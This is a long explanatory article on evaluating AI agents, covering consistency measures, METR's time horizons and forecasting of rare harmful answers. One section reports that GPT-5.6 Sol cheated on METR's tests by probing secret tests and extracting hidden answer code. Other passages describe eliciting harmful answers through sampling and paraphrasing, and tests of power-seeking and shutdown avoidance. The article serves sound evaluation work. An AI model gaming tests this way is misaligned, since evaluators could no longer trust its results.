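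The first version of the study covered 14 models and 18 months of releases. Adding newer models didn't change its conclusion. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, despite higher accuracy. GPT-5.5's scores vary by benchmark. Princeton's *Agent* page lists its overall reliability as 0.89 on one benchmark and 0.79 on the other, and its consistency as 0.84 and 0.61.

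Two features of the study may hide some progress in consistency. First, an agent that fails nearly everything is consistent. The least accurate of the 15 has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. As such an agent improves, many tasks that it always failed become tasks that it sometimes solves, so its consistency falls before it rises again. Second, most of the older models ran at temperature zero, but several newer ones are reasoning models that ran with their usual random sampling. Rabanser and colleagues warn that temperature zero may overstate the reliability users can expect, and it probably inflates the older models' scores in particular.

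Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On the dashboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.73 for outcome consistency and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.69, even though Pro solved more tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. That explanation doesn't fit these two models, because Flash varied both the mix and the order of its actions more than Pro did.

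### The same actions in a different order

All 15 agents scored higher for consistency in the mix of their actions than in the order, with dashboard averages of 0.84 and 0.70. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and conclude that agents need more stable planning.

Suppose an agent searches, opens a page, calculates and answers in one run, and in the next run calculates before it opens the page. The mix of actions is identical, so the mix score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements in four steps, so the order score is 0.5. But the order score also falls when an agent repeats actions. If it searches once and answers once in one run and does each twice in the next, the mix score is still 1 but the order score is at most 0.5. Some of the gap between 0.84 and 0.70 may therefore come from runs of different lengths.

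In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) investigated what changes the mix and order of an agent's actions. They ran two agents, Codex with GPT-5-mini and OpenHands with Kimi K2, on original tasks and on versions altered in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. In one altered version of SWE-bench Verified, the agents had to fetch the description of a software problem from a mock issue tracker. OpenHands solved only 25% of these tasks. Its mix of actions remained very similar, at 0.93, but its order score was 0.55. Codex scored 0.97 for mix and 0.58 for order.

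Raj and colleagues also looked at where in a run the actions differ. On data tasks with shuffled column headings, the differences between Codex's runs came on average 22% of the way through, and those between OpenHands' runs 48%. They consider late differences more worrying, because an agent often explores at the start but should have settled on an approach by the end. They also found that counting types of action is too coarse, since two runs can call the same tool with different settings and appear identical.

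An obvious objection to both path measures is that varied paths can be useful. An agent that knows several routes can get around an obstacle, and a customer doesn't care in which order it looked things up. Rabanser and colleagues reply that varied paths make an agent harder to audit, but they let users leave these measures out. The dashboard supports the objection, at least for Google's models:

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
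|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Mix of actions | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Order of actions | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Resources | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Calibration | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
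| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

*Averages over GAIA and τ-bench, from Princeton's dashboard.*

In both Gemini families, the newer model takes more varied paths than the older one but reaches the same result more often. Leaving out the path measures roughly doubles the newer model's gain in consistency, from 0.04 to 0.08 for Flash and from 0.05 to 0.10 for Pro.

### Rewording did more damage than faults

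Eight of the 15 agents scored perfectly on robustness to faults, and most did nearly as well when formats changed. Scores for robustness to rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at the lower end, lost about a quarter of its accuracy when instructions looked like hurried typing. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that agents handled faults better than rewording, since a server error seems more serious than a typo.

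The fault test was milder than its fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published procedure, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A fault therefore reaches the agent in only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that makes 20 calls would encounter no faults in about two-thirds of its runs.

The format changes were mild too, and harsher ones can make a model fail almost completely. Raj and colleagues switched a function-calling benchmark from JSON to XML, two common formats for structured data. The accuracy of OpenHands with Kimi K2 fell to 0.1% because the model wrote XML with mismatched tags and missing brackets, though it made the same calls correctly in JSON. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only some of the changes an agent encounters in use.

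Rewording the tasks hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think this is probably because an airline's booking tools allow few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does little damage, whereas on the open web it can start a completely different search. Some of the loss may also have come from GPT-4o accidentally changing the meaning of tasks when it reworded them. The researchers' filter removed only formatting debris and very short texts, so agents lost points for any such changes.

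### Better calibration, but little warning of failure

A user who knows when an agent is likely to fail can check its work in those cases and accept the rest. This requires discrimination, meaning that the agent tends to report higher confidence on tasks it solves than on tasks it fails. Calibration alone isn't enough, because an agent that solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the user decide which answers to check.

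Calibration improved considerably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did best. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Both newer Gemini models in the table are better calibrated than their predecessors but worse at telling successes from failures. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.54 on discrimination, barely above the 0.5 that random ratings would score. Most agents were still severely overconfident on τ-bench, where accepting only the most confident results was hardly better than accepting results at random for every model except Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

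The Brier score, the only part of predictability that counts towards overall reliability, partly hides this. An agent with accuracy a that always gives a as its confidence scores 1 − a(1 − a). Its score therefore rises from 0.75 at 50% accuracy to 0.84 at 80%, even though its ratings never distinguish one task from another. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.80 on GAIA and 0.82 on τ-bench, but a fixed rating of 80% on every task would have scored about 0.84 on both. Anyone who knew its average accuracy would have done better to use that figure for every task than to use the model's own ratings.

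### Safety outside the average

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If safety counted as a fourth equal part of overall reliability, a 1% chance of a high-severity violation would lower the total by only 0.0025, which would be easy to miss. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and recommend a hard constraint against any deterioration in it.

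Reporting safety separately solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. A 1% chance of a severe violation and a 4% chance of a minor one both give a score of 0.99. Users who want to know about the tail need the number of violations at each severity level, which the paper also reports for τ-bench. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

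These results depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and Rabanser and colleagues list safety measures validated by humans as future work. The harm score also treats some violations as less severe than GPT-4o's instructions do. GPT-4o rated severity from 0 to 10 and was told that 6 to 8 means "high", which includes exposing personal data. The scoring formula counts ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5.

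### Would a better model make these tests unnecessary?

A model that solves every task every time is also perfectly consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving accuracy ensures reliability only when accuracy is nearly perfect, and that evaluators keep writing harder benchmarks. The formula for outcome consistency supports their argument at current accuracy levels. An agent with accuracy a can score anywhere from (2a − 1)² to 1. At 80% accuracy, about the best in the study, that range is 0.36 to 1, so accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. At 99% it is 0.96 to 1, so measuring consistency separately adds almost nothing. Even then, accuracy on carefully worded tasks would not show what happens when users type carelessly.

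A more serious weakness is that the two benchmarks cover few of the jobs that agents do, and a different scaffold could change the results. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The faults they corrected in earlier tests show how much the scaffold matters. Agents could find the GAIA answers in a file on the test computer or on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and a missing software component made them fail every task with an Excel file. Both kinds of fault distort consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent that can look up the answer or can't open the file gets the same result every time.

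### Minimum results instead of one score

Rabanser and colleagues admit that the equal weights in their overall score are a subjective choice. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both have an overall reliability of 0.84, but GPT-5.5 copes better with rewording (0.95 against 0.85), and Gemini gets the same result more often (0.81 against 0.71). A company whose customers type carelessly should prefer GPT-5.5, and one that worries about treating customers in the same situation differently should prefer Gemini. The overall score hides this difference, as the mean score did with agents A and B.

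In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum, or "floor", for each. Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks. A profile describes one agent as a particular bank has set it up, including its model, tools and access rights. The bank specifies the degree of autonomy, setting, types of action and controls for which it claims the agent works reliably. The types of action range from reading data to moving money and giving other agents access rights.

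Testers would run each task repeatedly and report much the same measures as Rabanser and colleagues, plus others such as how often controls block a forbidden action. The bank has to set the floors before testing. An agent that falls below a safety floor gets no profile, however good its average performance. A profile expires after a set period, or when a change such as a new model could alter the agent's behaviour.

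The proposal also addresses the common argument that unreliable agents are acceptable if a person checks their work. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the output. Hsu and colleagues cite research showing that people who supervise a competent machine become inattentive, so they would examine how long reviewers take and how often they reject an agent's suggestion. They would also occasionally insert a wrong suggestion to see whether anyone notices. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent has to be classified in the profile as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

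Choosing the floors still takes judgement, and the draft doesn't supply the numbers. But a bank can defend a limit on wrong payments more easily than a weight of one-ninth for resource consistency, and with floors, a good result on one measure can't make up for a bad one on another. Strict floors require many runs. Running 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs, and even if all were independent and none contained a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

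## METR's time horizons: task length at 50% and at 80% success

An agent that meets a bank's floors on short tasks may miss them on long ones, because agents fail more often as tasks get longer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, uses this pattern to express an agent's ability as a length of time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

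### From human working times to a curve

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original suite had 170 tasks, and its successor, Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, has 228 (METR, 2026). For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times of professionals METR hired, who had about five years' experience on average. Times of one hour and four hours, for example, average to two. For the rest, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the professionals came to each task without background knowledge. A two-hour task is therefore two hours' work for a new hire, and someone who knows the project would need less time.

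The agent then attempts each task in six independent runs. How long it takes doesn't affect the horizon, and it is usually several times faster than a person. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If p is the probability of success on a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log2(h / t)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. The slope b is the amount by which the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task length doubles. At t = h the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are 1:1. At 80% success the odds are 4:1, and ln 4 is 1.39, so the 80% horizon lies 1.39/b doublings below the 50% horizon:

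80% horizon / 50% horizon = 2^(−1.39/b)

The 50% and 80% horizons both come from the same two-parameter curve, fitted to the agent's results on tasks of all lengths, so results on long tasks affect both. An agent that solves a few more 16-hour tasks gets a flatter curve, which can raise its 50% horizon and lower its 80% horizon, even though it did no worse on any task.

### A 99% horizon of seven seconds

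On the original suite, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The horizons differ by a factor of 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. The log-odds of success differ by 1.39 between them, so b, the change per doubling, is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.4. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third.

The same formula gives a horizon for any success rate. For 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, and ln 99 is 4.6. This puts the 99% horizon 11.3 doublings below 289 minutes, at about seven seconds. Taken literally, the formula implies that a model that completes half of five-hour tasks would fail more than 1% of tasks that take a person ten seconds.

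That figure comes from the shape of the logistic curve, since the suite has far too few tasks to measure a 99% success rate at any one length. An exponential curve with the same 50% horizon would put the 99% horizon at 4.2 minutes, about 37 times longer. The two curves can give similar results over the range that tests cover. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both to models' results on a collection of mathematical programming problems and found nearly the same ranking of models, with horizons of the same order of magnitude.

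METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If faulty grading made 2% of the short tasks impossible, no agent could reach 99% at any length. Even with perfect tasks, an agent would have to complete about 300 in a row to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 99%, but the whole suite has only 228 tasks.

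### The half-life hypothesis

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simple explanation of these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

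This is what would happen if a long task were a chain of steps that the agent had to get right, and the agent seldom recovered from a mistake. The hypothesis fixes the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon at ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32. The best model when Ord wrote, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data. tdo (2025) collected METR's figures for two later models in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts.

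| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life hypothesis | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

*METR's published estimates. Claude Mythos Preview ran on the newer suite, the others on the original one.*

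Every ratio is below 0.32. Claude Opus 4.5's is by far the lowest, but it depends heavily on how the curve is fitted. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's public data with different weights and a different selection of tasks, and got a 50% horizon of 132 minutes and a ratio of 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite. METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, after it had published the 289-minute figure. The ratios are still low in Zhao's refit, where the slopes for the ten leading models on the newer suite imply ratios between 0.10 and 0.25.

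Gus Hamilton, a blogger, fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, with an extra parameter κ. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Zhao reports that Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The ratio of 0.09 between the 80% and 50% horizons would correspond to a κ of 0.48. In February 2026 Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a half-life and that their failure rates decline during a task. On this view, agents do better than the half-life hypothesis predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

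But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. If an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on the hard half of the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the easy half, its 80% horizon over all tasks is about 7 minutes and its 50% horizon about 49 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.15, although the failure rate is constant within every task. The hard tasks lower the agent's success rate on short tasks, and beyond an hour almost all its successes come from the easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao proves that any logistic curve of METR's type with a ratio of 0.25 or less could come from tasks with constant failure rates, and that it could equally come from tasks on which the failure rate rises.

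Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, the chance of succeeding twice at a task (pass^2) equals the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. The pass^2 curve is then the ordinary success curve shifted by exactly one doubling of task length, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A falling failure rate would shift it further, and a rising one less far. Zhao compared runs launched at different times for the five leading models on the original suite and found shifts of only 0.24 to 0.43 doublings, with all five 95% intervals below 1. This points to a failure rate that rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

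The evidence is weaker on the newer suite, where none of the ten leading models has an interval below 1 when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. A small shift could also mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Deciding between these explanations would require repeated runs on shorter and longer versions of the same task, and METR's data don't include such runs.

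### Success on half the tasks or half the time

An agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks might have an even chance of solving each one, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. METR reports that GPT-5 fell between these two cases. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded in every run of about a third of the tasks, failed in every run of another third, and had mixed results on the remaining third.

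Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, every run ended the same way. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

A company therefore can't use an agent's 80% horizon to predict how often the agent will succeed at one particular task of that length, which could be every time or never. The horizon also doesn't show how much shorter tasks must be if the agent has to succeed repeatedly. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which METR's agents have a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs. Zhao reports that this length was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of one length were equally hard, an agent would need an 84% success rate on each (0.84^4 is about 0.5), and for a model whose 80% horizon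 is a quarter of its 50% horizon, that length would be 5.3 times shorter. Requiring repeated success shortens the horizon less than the ordinary curve suggests, because agents tend to succeed on the same tasks each time.

### Too few long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves, or it can't tell where success drops to 50%. The best models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee adds that METR staff, including David Rein, have publicly warned how noisy this estimate is.

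Of the 228 tasks in the newer suite, 31 take humans eight hours or longer. METR has measured human times for only five of these, and the other times are estimates. With so little data on the longest tasks, the ranking of models can depend on how the data is analyzed. According to Lee, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its figure for GPT-5.2, which would put GPT-5.2 at about 6 hours. Zhao's refit of METR's data puts GPT-5.2 ahead, at 17 hours compared with 11 for Claude Opus 4.6.

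METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite has more tasks near the model's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, but that estimate comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so uncertainty about the slope affects it too.

METR's later assessments have used other tests as well. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five tasks, including a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In the title of METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

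### How to score a run that cheats

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

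Before fitting the curve, METR has to decide how to treat runs in which the model cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on this decision, and that METR considered none of the values reliable.

Each way of scoring a cheating run has a drawback. Scoring it as a failure may make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Dropping it leaves too easy a sample if models cheat mostly on tasks they find hard. The choice matters so much because the suite has few long tasks, with only five of 16 hours or more by The Decoder's count. Rescoring a few runs can therefore determine whether the curve drops to 50% within the range of the tests or far beyond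 it.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people then review the suspicious runs. A horizon therefore also depends on how much cheating the reviewers catch. METR says the prompts in the agent software can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different horizon from another evaluator.

Counting cheating as failure is natural when evaluating a model for deployment, because a company that asks for working software has no use for a program that passes the tests without working. It is harder to decide how to count cheating when estimating what a model could do if it tried, since finding a way into a hidden test suite also takes skill.

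### Which success rate matters

Kwa and colleagues chose 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate, and they found that the choice of level hardly affected the trend. In their original data, as Ord reports, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. If both keep growing at the same rate, the 80% horizon reaches any given task length a fixed time after the 50% horizon does. With a doubling time of seven months, that delay is about a year if the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and two years at Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09.

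The two horizons don't always grow at the same rate. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon didn't even double. A commenter on tdo's post took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress. He read the scenario's curve as reaching four hours at 80% by the end of 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 was at 27 minutes that December. But within months, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon passed three hours. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the growth is at least 16-fold at 50% and 12-fold at 80%, though the two models were measured on different task suites. Forecasters who looked only at the 80% figures in late 2025 would have seen almost no progress just before a large jump.

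Critics doubt that either level is a good guide to real work. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objected in 2025 to the 50% criterion and to measuring difficulty by human time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, finds the 80% figures much more modest but still easy to over-interpret, because a program can grade every task and mistakes carry a penalty in hardly any of them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. From June to October 2026, the 80% horizon on that work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. By contrast, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence in early 2026 that forecasts she had made a month before already seemed much too conservative. Naam's and Cotra's findings are compatible if models are improving faster on well-specified tasks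 than on the messier ones in Naam's data.

A 50% success rate isn't necessarily too low for deployment, since METR's human professionals also succeeded only about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, according to Ord. But many jobs need 99% or more, and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a record horizon won't by itself persuade companies to hand work over.

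If a failed attempt does no damage, the success rate a user needs depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and they do it themselves if the agent fails. With a 50% success rate and a 20-minute check, the person spends an average of 20 minutes plus half of three hours, or 1 hour 50 minutes. If the check takes two hours, the average rises to three and a half hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. Delegation saves time on average when the success rate exceeds the checking time divided by the time the task takes a person. That threshold is 11% in the first case and 67% in the second.

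## Harmful answers too rare to appear in a test

The break-even rule for delegated work assumes that a failed attempt wastes only the time it takes to check. Some failures do harm before anyone can check them, for example when a chatbot gives a user working instructions for a weapon. Developers train models to refuse requests for such instructions, so a test of a thousand queries may not produce any harmful answers. The same model could still produce some after release, when it may answer billions of queries.

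### What a clean test rules out

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, then all n trials succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean test is compatible with any p that would produce a clean result reasonably often. By convention, that means at least 5% of the time, so the largest compatible p solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 3.0, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures is about 3/n.

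After 1,000 clean trials the bound is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials. The bound holds only if the test queries resemble those that users will send.

A one-in-a-million failure has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million uses (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63). A million uses produce one failure on average, but some sets of a million contain several and about 37% contain none. At a billion uses a day, the same failure would occur about 1,000 times a day.

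### One refusal can hide very different risks

Because a language model samples its words at random, a query that it refuses once may get a harmful answer on another attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled answer shows a given behaviour. A test that samples one answer per query will usually record a refusal whether the elicitation probability of a harmful answer is 5% or one in a billion.

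In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 openly harmful requests to five small open models. With one answer per request at temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B 0.3%. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama had answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Olmo 17.9%.

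Another language model judged the answers, and with this many samples even rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that always refused would still appear to have given a harmful answer to 63% of requests. Olmo's share of 17.9% limits how large this error could be. If the judge's mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers, because a higher rate would have produced a larger share. Unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's answers, most of the requests in Llama's 74% probably did draw a harmful answer.

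### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use elicitation probabilities from a small test to forecast what will happen in a much larger deployment. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Rank the queries. Let Q(n) be the 1/n quantile, the value that only one query in n exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest p is an estimate of Q(100) and the highest is an estimate of Q(1,000).
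3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p, and every score converts back into a probability below 1, so the forecast can never exceed 100%.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

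The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel, the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type here by analogy with the scaling laws of language model training. They don't prove this, and they leave testing the fit for each forecast to later work.

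A straight line in the score means that −log p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% at least 0.001. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the forecast applies the same one-quarter reduction for each further tenfold increase.

| Share of queries | −log p | Elicitation probability |
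|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 4.00 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 3.00 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5% |

If the probability instead kept growing tenfold at each step, it would reach 10% at one query in 100,000 and 100% at one in a million.

The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the riskiest query in this example had a probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for one in 100,000 would be 0.6%; with a probability of 0.002, it would be 6%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this effect, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the results still vary with which queries are in the test.

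They use the line for three kinds of forecast:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries. The forecast is simply Q(n), so it is 2% for 100,000 queries in the example.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, the line reaches 50% at about one query in 100 billion, so queries that produce the behaviour more often than not should be extremely rare.
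- **Aggregate risk** is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once. It equals 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p). If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.0001, the aggregate risk is 63%, although no single query is dangerous by itself.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast what would happen in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000. They ran the tests on two Claude models and their base versions.

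Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments the researchers used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, or of one key word in it, which a model can compute without sampling. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a log-normal distribution to all the queries, so ordinary queries influenced the result as much as risky ones.

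| Forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

*Average error in orders of magnitude, from Jones and colleagues. An error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.*

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error for the worst query from 2.0 to 1.3, while the log-normal fit hardly improved. The log-normal fit's forecasts of behaviour frequency got worse with more data, because slightly underestimating the extreme quantiles leads to greatly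 underestimating how many queries cross a threshold.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, since they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with an ideal of 50%, but even the exact value of Q(n) would be below the highest of n queries 63% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the one-in-a-million failure. The method's bias towards overestimating is therefore larger than the comparison with 50% suggests.

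Two further experiments came closer to real use. In one, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word anywhere. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because the probabilities were larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

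In the other, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 90,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to assist a sales team. Where no instructions in the test had made the model more likely than not to pick the undesirable choice, the average error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does in open-ended work.

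### Where the forecasts may fail

All these experiments drew the test queries and the deployment queries from the same source, but real users change their behaviour, and people who want harmful answers adapt to what works. Angell and colleagues show how much wording alone can matter. They had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the target model's safeguards. For one request, they estimated Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer at about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. A test that used only the original requests would miss most of that risk.

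Jones and colleagues recommend building tests from past usage or a small trial release, then updating the forecast after deployment as real queries come in. Updating it would catch a gradual change in what users ask, but not a new attack on its first day.

They simulated deployments with at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. They argue that extending the line to billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation, but nobody has checked this because a test set of that size is too expensive. If the tail of the score distribution changes shape beyond the range they checked, the ten highest scores in a small test may not show it.

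### Sampling from an altered model

The fixed-answer shortcut misses every other wording of the same harmful information. To estimate the whole elicitation probability without huge numbers of samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They sampled from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers often, then corrected for the alteration.

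Let T(x) be the probability that the target model gives answer x, U(x) the probability that the unsafe version gives it, and h(x) a marker that is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Multiplying and dividing by U(x) changes nothing, so

P(harmful) = Σ T(x) h(x) = Σ U(x) × [T(x)/U(x)] × h(x)

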